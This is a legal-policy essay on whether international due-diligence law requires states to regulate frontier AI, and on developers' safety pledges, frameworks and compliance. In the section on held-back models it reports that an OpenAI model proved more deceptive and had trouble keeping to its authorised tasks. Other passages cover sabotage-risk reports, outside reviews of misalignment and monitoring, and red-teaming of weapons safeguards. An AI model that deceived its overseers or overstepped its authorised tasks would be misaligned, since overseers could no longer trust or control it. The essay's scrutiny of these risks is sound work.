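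The precedents that the Court cited for this standard are less consistent. One was *Pulp Mills*, and the other was its 1980 judgment holding Iran responsible for failing to protect the American embassy in Tehran from the militants who seized it. Iran's failure had little to do with legislation, because the embassy needed guards. The duty to control private actors evidently requires different measures in different circumstances. But frontier AI development is much more like running a pulp mill than seizing an embassy, because it is a continuing industrial activity by known companies.

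### The case against a duty to legislate

A government that wanted to rely on pledges would first point to the law of the sea convention. Under Articles 207 and 212, states "shall adopt laws and regulations" against marine pollution from land and through the atmosphere. These articles would be redundant if due diligence already required legislation. On this view, ITLOS was describing due diligence under a treaty that required laws anyway, and the ICJ then treated that description as customary law without showing that it was. In paragraph 281, the ICJ cited earlier decisions but no evidence of what states do or accept as law.

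This is a fair criticism of the ICJ's method, but it applies less well to ITLOS. The tribunal derived the national system from article 194, the convention's general obligation to prevent pollution, before it turned to the more specific articles. It said that those articles "complement and elaborate" the general obligation, and it described laws and regulations as "a formal means to give effect to necessary measures". Treaties often repeat a general duty in more detail. Still, the tribunal's second phrase implies that a measure and the law that gives effect to it are separate, which leaves slight room to argue that a state could take the necessary measures without passing laws.

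The government would next argue that due diligence is flexible. The ICJ said that what diligence demands depends on the particular circumstances. The Court's first summary of its elements, in paragraph 136, mentions "appropriate" measures but not legislation. Perhaps diligence usually involves a national system but does not always require one. This must be right for some countries, since a state with no frontier developers hardly needs a law on how to train frontier models. The argument is less convincing for a rich state with several such developers, because the factors that adjust the standard of care, such as the size of the danger and the state's capacity to act, all raise the standard it must meet.

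A government could make a better argument from the word "necessary". Both courts asked for the legislation and enforcement necessary to regulate an activity, so a government might say that no legislation is necessary if companies already take every sensible precaution. ITLOS would probably not accept this. It read the word broadly in article 194, to cover indispensable measures and also others that "make it possible to achieve" the objective. (It was interpreting the treaty there, not its own later phrase, but nothing suggests that it had changed its mind by then.) The argument is also wrong about what the legislation has to be necessary for. Both courts wrote "necessary to regulate", and a pledge does not regulate anybody, though it may well reduce a danger.

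The only part of the argument that holds is that a government need not pass a law specifically about AI. Neither court required a special statute for each danger, and developers are already subject to many general laws, including those on computer crime, export controls and liability for defective products. But the existing law has to regulate the right activity. A statute that punishes someone for hacking a hospital does little to make a developer test a model before releasing it, or withhold one that fails the test.

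The opinions also leave open how quickly a state must set up a national system. Legislating takes time, so a government cannot have a system ready as soon as it learns of a danger. The courts said only that a state's limited means do not excuse undue delay. A government could reasonably argue that pledges are an acceptable stopgap while it writes rules, but it could not argue this for long if it did not intend to write any.

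### Whether non-binding standards help

Both courts treated non-binding norms as relevant to what states must do. According to ITLOS, the internationally agreed standards that states must take into account under articles 207 and 212 include norms "both binding and non-binding in nature". The ICJ said in paragraph 287 of its opinion that the current standards for judging diligence may come from non-binding norms, including recommended technical norms and practices. A developer's safety framework is also a non-binding document about technical practice, but that does not by itself show that a state can meet its duty by relying on one.

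A company's promise about its own behaviour does not fall within ITLOS's category, which consists of "internationally agreed" standards. The ICJ's wording is looser, and a testing method that most of the industry had adopted might qualify as a recommended technical practice.

Even then, the norm would not replace the state's own rules. Under article 207, states take international standards into account when they adopt laws. ITLOS explained that states must consider these standards in good faith but do not have to copy them. Similarly, the river treaty in *Pulp Mills* referred to the guidelines of international technical bodies, and the ICJ held that the rules each country prescribed in its own legal system had to be in keeping with those guidelines.

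Suppose an international body recommended that developers test every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. If a host state's law did not require this test, an injured state could ask why not. The recommendation would have made the host state's duty more demanding, even though it was not binding. Non-binding standards are therefore more likely to help a claimant than to help a government that has no rules.

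ITLOS's list of enforcement methods is slightly more useful to a government that relies on voluntary commitments. Alongside inspection, investigation and prosecution, the tribunal included "administrative guidance", in which officials tell companies what they expect without ordering them to do it. A government that negotiates safety pledges with developers is doing something similar. But the tribunal was listing ways to ensure compliance with laws and regulations, so guidance can count as enforcement only if there is a law to enforce.

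The closest thing to a ruling on pledges is a 2011 advisory opinion from the tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber on states that sponsor companies to mine the deep seabed. The chamber concluded that a sponsoring state could not meet its obligations just by signing a contract with the company. The convention required laws and regulations, and the chamber was also concerned that outsiders would find it hard to check whether a state relying on a contract had done its part. Most pledges are weaker than a contract because they are unenforceable. A government relying on pledges could reply that the seabed rules expressly demanded legislation, and that safety frameworks are usually public, which partly meets the chamber's concern about transparency.

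Climate policy had plenty of voluntary commitments too. In Völkerrechtsblog's *The Private Life of the ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2025), the climate lawyer Harro van Asselt cites a finding that net zero targets covered companies earning 65% of the revenue of the world's 2,000 largest. Van Asselt notes that many such targets lack credible plans or interim goals. The ICJ required states to regulate private emitters at a time when these promises were common. It would be going too far to say that it considered the promises and rejected them, because the passages on due diligence do not discuss them. (One sentence in the opinion does refer to "an entirely voluntary contribution", which states may not use to escape scrutiny, but it concerns governments' contributions to international cooperation and not companies' pledges.)

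### The commission and the human rights courts

Article 5 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm offers the best textual support for a government that does not want to legislate. It requires states to take the necessary "legislative, administrative or other action", including suitable monitoring mechanisms. The word "or" suggests that states can choose among these types of action. The 1985 treaty on the ozone layer similarly calls for "legislative or administrative measures", as the ICJ noted.

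Article 6 limits this choice because it requires a state's prior authorisation for any activity that the articles cover. An operator that needs permission is subject to a binding rule, whether a parliament or an official grants the permission, and a company cannot grant it to itself. According to the commission's commentary, the state need not involve itself in the operational details of activities that private companies carry out, but it must establish a regulatory framework and apply it. "Other action" therefore probably adds to that framework.

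The European Court of Human Rights went further in *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004). In 1993 a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul buried the slum houses below it in waste, killing 39 people, including nine close relatives of the man who brought the case. An expert report had warned the authorities of the danger two years earlier. The court held that Turkey had violated the right to life. It said a state's regulations on dangerous activities must govern their licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision. The regulations must also "make it compulsory for all those concerned to take practical measures" to protect people whose lives are at risk.

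By that standard, a state cannot rely on voluntary precautions alone to protect against a dangerous activity. The case is a limited precedent for AI. Public authorities were responsible for the tip, although the court said that the duty applies to any activity, "whether public or not". The victims lived in Turkey, so the case did not involve cross-border harm. The court also allowed governments some latitude in setting priorities and spending their resources. The judgment interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and France but not the United States or China.

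The Inter-American Court of Human Rights gave states the most detailed instructions, in a climate opinion published three weeks before the ICJ's. According to Peel, the court said that states should urge companies to take effective measures against climate change, but must also pass laws requiring companies to identify and address their effects on human rights and the climate throughout their supply chains. They must make companies disclose their emissions and act to reduce them, and adopt rules against misleading environmental claims and undue corporate influence on politics.

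The court therefore asked states both to urge companies to act and to compel them. It wanted companies' internal checks to include continuous monitoring, independent assessment and public access to relevant information. It also said that states must supervise the companies that create the greatest risks more strictly than others. Most of this would be easy to adapt to AI developers.

The opinion's legal force is more limited. It interprets regional human rights treaties, and Peel points out that the United States has no binding relationship with the court and Canada has never accepted its jurisdiction. Peel also quotes the lawyer Eoin Jackson, who finds the opinion unclear on whether companies have climate obligations of their own or only those that states impose on them. This uncertainty does not help a host state, because the court told states to establish the obligations in domestic law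 either way.

### How scholars read the passages

Legal scholars have mostly read the ICJ's opinion as requiring states to regulate private actors. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, calls this the opinion's "golden thread" and treats the national system as part of the classic formulation of due diligence. Foster also stresses that the customary duty will still bind the United States after it leaves the Paris Agreement.

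In a short note for the University of Auckland, Foster observes that the opinion pays "relatively little attention" to the role of private actors, which keeps the focus on governments. The two comments are compatible, because the Court said almost nothing about what companies must do but said repeatedly, if briefly, that states must control them.

Van Asselt, in Völkerrechtsblog, reads the ICJ's opinion as affirming an obligation to regulate private emissions and enforce those regulations, but adds that the Court "falls short of spelling out the contents" of that obligation. Vanuatu and others had cited a statement by UN human rights bodies that states must hold private actors accountable for harm they cause abroad. The Court did not follow them, and its discussion of human rights referred more generally to "necessary measures". Van Asselt thinks it was unrealistic to expect detailed instructions.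 Van Asselt's reading seems the fairest summary of the opinion, which therefore gives much firmer support to the claim that a state must regulate than to any particular regulation.

Peel sees all three climate opinions as part of a "turn" towards corporate accountability, but admits that three non-binding opinions may seem a weak basis for one. Peel also reads the Paris Agreement passages more strictly than a defender of pledges would, arguing that a state's compliance depends partly on how adequately it regulates private emitters. If Peel is right, the difference between "may include" in paragraph 253 and "must" in paragraph 281 matters less than it seems.

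Governments are more divided than these scholars. In May 2026 the General Assembly voted 141 to 8, with 28 abstentions, to welcome the ICJ's opinion and call on all states to comply with the obligations it had identified. The United States voted against. Its vote does not release it from customary law, but suggests that it would contest the Court's reading in any later dispute, including one about AI. The case law may also grow. According to IGSD's *International Environmental Law and Policy 6th Ed Supplement Climate Change AOs* (2026), a request for a fourth climate opinion was pending before the African Court in August 2026.

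### What the cases require

Where the duty of prevention applies, the following points are settled, in the sense that ITLOS or the ICJ has stated them plainly and the other has said nothing to contradict them:

- The state must take measures of its own, and its diligence extends to what private companies do under its jurisdiction.
- It must enforce its rules with some vigilance and monitor the operators they cover.
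- It must assess serious risks to the environment before an activity goes ahead, and notify and consult other states where appropriate.
- A court can decide objectively whether all this is enough.
- For greenhouse gases, the measures must include binding regulation of private emitters.

These points are arguable:

- Every activity that poses a serious danger to other states requires some binding rules. This is the better reading of paragraph 281, but the ICJ has not yet applied it outside environmental law.
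- General laws are sufficient if they reach the dangerous activity itself. The courts' wording allows this, though they have not tested it.
- The state must license the activity or authorise it in advance. The commission and the European Court of Human Rights say so for dangerous activities, but neither ITLOS nor the ICJ included it in the definition of a national system.
- Companies must submit to independent assessment and publish relevant information. Only the Inter-American Court has spelled this out.
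- A state may rely on pledges for a limited time while it prepares binding rules.

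## What have developers promised, and have they kept their promises?

Since 2023, frontier developers have signed three main sets of joint commitments, and many have also published their own safety frameworks. They have kept a fair number of specific promises, and in the autumn of 2026 two developers slowed their own work for safety reasons. But the most demanding promise, to stop if a model becomes too dangerous to make safe, has proved the least durable.

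### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models for dangerous abilities ("red-teaming"), to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to protect the weights of unreleased models from theft. They also promised to reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

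The commitments were worded narrowly. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time. For the September signatories, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. The companies also said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. They were presenting their pledges as an interim measure before regulation, which is the only use of pledges that the climate opinions seem to allow.

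Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, among them Zhipu of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and the British government had added more by February 2025, according to its page on the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents. Each company promised to:

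- set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it adequately reduced them;
- explain how it would keep the risks below those thresholds;
- in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not;
- publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France.

The promise not to develop or deploy is stronger than anything in the 2023 commitments, because it could require a company to give up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and may proceed if it judges the remaining risk low enough. The signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve" with the science, as long as they explain the changes publicly. This clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the one that contains the promise not to develop or deploy. A company that raises a threshold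 and publicly explains why has therefore arguably kept its promise.

The promise to publish was easier to check because it had a deadline. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the French summit in February 2025, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42.

### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France obtained the newest set of promises on 9 November 2026. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) says the Seoul commitments, among other efforts, laid the groundwork. Developers promised to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They also promised mechanisms to shut down any model within their control, including during training and when only their own staff are using it.

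Developers have made a much weaker promise on outside testing. In the copy in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then again "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that now allows no outside testing could cite that as its existing practice.

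The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. On paper this goes further than the Seoul commitments, because it brings in official standards. But the promise means little in a country whose authorities have not established or recognised any.

The governments also recognised a need for legal frameworks that make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. A government that signed this would find it hard to argue later that it had thought law unnecessary.

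*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the call, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch government's list adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, for a total of nine countries and nine companies. The call remains open to new signatories, which may explain the extra countries (Anadolu Ajansı, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary took part in the talks.

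CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call has no effective means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. Each company can therefore sign it and keep the thresholds it has already chosen.

### How a threshold triggers a safeguard

Anthropic's framework is one of the oldest and most detailed. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in early December. The policy's central table has a row for each dangerous capability. One column defines the threshold, another states what Anthropic plans to do when a model reaches it, and a third describes what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do.

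The first row concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. Anthropic then applies protections it calls ASL-3, which include classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers), controls on who may bypass them, rewards for people who find ways around them, and tighter security. The industry-wide standard is more demanding in form, because a developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too, but does not guarantee it.

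The threshold for automated AI research is more quantitative. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It will also treat it as crossed if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation plausibly explains much of the change. In Anthropic's example, developers' computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the speed fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

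This is precise enough for an outsider to test in principle, but Anthropic holds most of the data, and someone still has to judge why progress sped up.

Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry differ most at this threshold. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that neither attackers backed by a major state nor malicious employees, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. For itself, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, tests of its models' behaviour, and published risk reports with outside review. These steps are useful, but a company could complete all of them and still be unable to make that argument. Anthropic openly says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

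Anthropic also decides when to change the policy, which it calls a "living document". By July 2026 it had issued nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026. It has some internal checks. According to its log of revisions, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that helps choose its board, gained the power in April 2026 to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But no public authority has to agree to a change. By contrast, the owner of the Uruguayan pulp mill could not have rewritten the conditions that the environment ministry attached to the mill's authorisation.

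### How companies scored on the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check of whether companies did what they had promised the White House. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored each of the 16 companies using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately made each of the 480 scoring decisions, agreed on 363 (75.6%), and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

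The average score was 53.3%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. The individual scores printed in the paper for the second group average about 43%, so one of them is probably a misprint. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80.0% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

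The averages conceal large differences between promises:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92.2% |
| Sharing information with other companies | 56.3% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |
| Sharing non-public information with government | 12.5% |

The top score overstates the industry's performance, because half the companies made no models that produce sound or images and so had nothing to label. The eight that made such models averaged 83.9%. For protecting model weights, the paper gives an average of 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure is possible, because eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five met more than two of the three indicators, so the average cannot exceed 20.8%.

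A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish evidence, and they have good reasons not to describe their defences against thieves in detail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this. They also scored generously in places, giving credit for any constructive step even when the company did other things that worked against the same goal. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although its encrypted messaging makes abuse harder to detect.

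Companies can also score highly for doing what they would have done without a pledge. For example, every company reported what its models could do, but companies like to advertise that anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories later report whether their commitments changed their behaviour. Nobody required this in 2023, so even OpenAI's 83.3% may partly reflect what it would have done without any pledge.

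The weak result on sharing information with government is consistent with an earlier case in Britain. Four leading developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to let outsiders test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that in late April 2024 three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access. Because the commitment was voluntary, the institute could not compel them to provide it.

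### How companies changed their frameworks

Anthropic at first fell short of its own rules in small ways, and then adjusted them. When it revised its policy in October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after the deadline, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for eliciting a model's full abilities. It said these lapses posed minimal risk, which seems plausible. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Few industries report on themselves so candidly, but a regulated company that missed a deadline could not normally double it on its own authority.

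The much larger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed its commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under the original policy, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. According to Firstpost, Anthropic attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

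Anthropic made a serious argument that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. It replaced the old rule with a public roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports, and some commitments that apply only when it is confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions. It later clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit.

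The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers of the company thought it had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded developers' safety promises were worthless. That goes too far, since Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy and announced the change openly. The revision is hard to reconcile with its promise in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it cannot contain, although the clause about evolving approaches probably allows it. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected that to happen.

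OpenAI had moved in a similar direction a year earlier. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said that its revised framework had stronger requirements for reducing severe risks. But it also said that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported. A critical review, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the clearer structure and the new attention to models that OpenAI uses internally. It still concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

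Two leading developers have therefore made some of their precautions depend on what their competitors do. In early 2025, as Wildeford recounts, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, and it too gave competition as one reason. Google gave up that pledge just as easily, although it had little to do with accidents or loss of control.

Other changes strengthened the frameworks or showed them working. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work, as it had promised to do for each clearly more capable model. It had also promised to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished the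 system in October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged for itself whether the system met the goal, but it had set the test and the deadline in advance.

OpenAI's framework led to a prompt public warning in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a forthcoming model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. The company had come to that conclusion only the night before. A government without its own testers would have had no other quick way to find out.

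Some of these commitments stopped being purely voluntary in 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit with new laws in California and the European Union.

### Models that companies held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

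OpenAI gave up a planned product because of its own test results while in close competition with other companies, which is good evidence that companies sometimes restrain themselves without a legal order. It is weaker evidence that a government can count on such restraint, because OpenAI chose the tests, set the standard and decided the consequences of failing.

Two months later, Anthropic showed restraint at an earlier stage of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The key passage, reproduced in StanislavKrym's (2026) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, puts the delay at at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's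 alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. A commenter under the post added that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making models more capable to making them safer. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

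Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay and estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities worldwide by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is probably so small mainly because Anthropic's other research and everyone else's continue during the delay.

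Both men can be right, because one was describing how much the delay hurts a company and the other how much time it gains for everyone. The estimate also leaves out the delay's main purpose. If six weeks' work stops a thief from stealing the model, or corrects a dangerous tendency in it, the delay is worthwhile even if it gains no time.

Lifland thinks another of Anthropic's measures would do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. If it did this throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the group's model predicts a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the model predicts would delay the first milestone by about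 two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they suggest that the voluntary wait would cause only a fraction of the delay that Amodei's proposed law would.

### What outside reviewers found

Anthropic's risk reports are the closest thing to an audited account of whether a framework is working. The company published one in August 2026, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of it. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims nobody had intended. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had been low as of July.

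But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. That should worry a government that relies on frameworks. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also suspected, from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

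If they are right, much of the safety people enjoyed in mid-2026 came from a limit on what the models could do, not from anyone keeping a promise. Anthropic and its competitors are working to remove that limit.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but reviewers who need a company's permission to publish are in a weak position if it refuses.

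METR had much more access for its next assessments, which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. According to the contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons since its previous report. Anthropic's log of revisions presents such changes as clarifications or better descriptions of the danger, and they may well be. But Anthropic wrote the threshold for automated research, revised it and judged whether its own models had reached it, and the outsiders who looked most closely were not sure that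 it had judged correctly.

METR could not show the public much of its reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its overall conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. This is a fair reason, and arguably a safety reason, but a neighbouring country trying to judge how much danger it faces would still have to take METR's word for it.

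### What a company's record can prove about its government

If an AI system does serious damage abroad and the injured state brings a claim, the host state could cite its developers' good record in its defense. The record would be relevant because it might show that the danger was smaller than the injured state alleges, or that the accident happened despite careful precautions. It might also help show that officials had some reason to think the developers were careful.

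But the score of 69% measures only what the companies did. Wang and colleagues also found that the White House had created no mechanism to monitor whether companies carried out their 2023 commitments, or to inform the public about it. That finding is less helpful to the United States, because in *Pulp Mills* the ICJ had counted such monitoring among a state's own tasks.

The study's best evidence for the United States is that OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that scored on sharing information with government, had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models directly and assess the risks. Because this involved action by the government, it would probably count for more in court than a perfect score that companies had earned without official involvement, although it covered only two of the 16 companies.

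A bad record matters mainly as a warning to the government. After February 2026, any government could read in Anthropic's policy that the company would not promise to follow its own safety recommendations unless its competitors did. Anthropic added that the best way to put those recommendations into practice was probably for third parties to govern all frontier developers, possibly through national regulation. In the passages Lifland quotes from the November essay, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block the release or even the training of dangerous models. The United States would find it hard to persuade a court that it had reasonably left these risks to Anthropic's judgement when Anthropic had publicly asked for regulation.

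## How far do the United States and other host states rely on voluntary commitments?

The United States relies on voluntary commitments for most of the gravest risks of frontier AI, but it has used more legal force than its statements suggest. No federal statute requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it. In June 2026, however, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It has since drawn up, but will not publish, a framework for reviewing new models. California and New York have passed binding laws on frontier AI despite federal efforts to discourage them.

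### The 2023 order and its repeal

The federal government came closest to a general rule on frontier models with an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president direct private industry. It required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of their safety tests. They did not have to pass any test or ask permission to release a model.

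The Commerce Department proposed detailed reporting rules in September 2024 but had not finished them when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he told agencies to review what they had done under the old order, undo whatever obstructed American leadership in AI, and help write a plan.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, coincidentally the day the ICJ delivered its climate opinion. The Court told states to regulate dangerous private activities, whereas the plan called for removing regulation. But the plan also supported some safety work, recommending that the renamed US AI Safety Institute, a government centre, evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers. Just Security found that some AI safety advocates gave qualified support to many of the plan's recommendations, and judged that the plan's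 effect would depend on how the administration carried it out.

### The dispute over state laws

With little federal law in place, US states became the main source of binding rules, and the administration's allies in Congress tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate's version tied a similar ban to federal funding. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

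Trump tried again to curb state AI laws by executive order on 11 December 2025. According to the law firm Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), the order let the attorney general sue states over AI laws that the attorney general considers unconstitutional. It also revived funding conditions like those Congress had just declined to enact. An earlier draft had leaked and met opposition in Congress, including from Republicans, according to the law firm MoFo (2025). The final order called for a federal law to override state laws, but expressly limited that request. The law firm DWT (2025) thought states were certain to challenge any concrete step the administration took.

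The order did not repeal any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, little more than a week later. California's equivalent came into force on 1 January 2026. (Both mainly require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.)

These laws matter internationally because a country answers for all its public authorities, regional as well as national. The International Law Commission set out this rule in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The ICJ had already applied it to the United States in March 1999, when its order in *LaGrand* told the country to take "all measures at its disposal" to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen while the case was pending. The Court observed that Arizona's governor had to comply with the country's international undertakings. Arizona carried out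 the execution the same day, and in 2001 the Court held that the United States had breached the order.

The rule also works in a country's favour. A statute passed by California counts as a measure taken by the United States, just as a failure by Arizona counts as a failure by the United States. Californian statutes are particularly useful because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that plaintiffs in San Francisco have already sued OpenAI under a Californian computer-crime statute over the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

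If the federal government blocked the state laws, it would remove the best evidence that the United States regulates frontier AI at all. A federal law that was at least as protective would make up for that loss. But overriding the state laws without replacing them would itself be conduct of the United States, and an injured foreign state could cite it.

Even an unsuccessful attempt would somewhat weaken the United States' position, because it would have to defend itself abroad with statutes that its own attorney general had threatened to challenge at home. A court would probably still count those statutes while they remained in force, but it might also ask how vigorously a U.S. state enforces a law if enforcement could bring a federal lawsuit or a loss of funding.

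### The June 2026 order and the withdrawn models

By the summer of 2026 the administration had become more worried about what frontier models could do. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework in which developers would give the government early access to their most powerful models. The access would last up to 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order said that it did not require a licence or permit.

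The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes the order as aimed at cybersecurity risks and sees it as an attempt to reconcile the administration's dislike of regulation with its recognition that it had to get involved. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order created the basic structure of a workable regulatory system but failed to make it mandatory.

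On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different law to bar foreigners from Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. It relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners and can apply even when the foreigner is inside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. They returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center called the ban "chaotic" and suggested that it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI.

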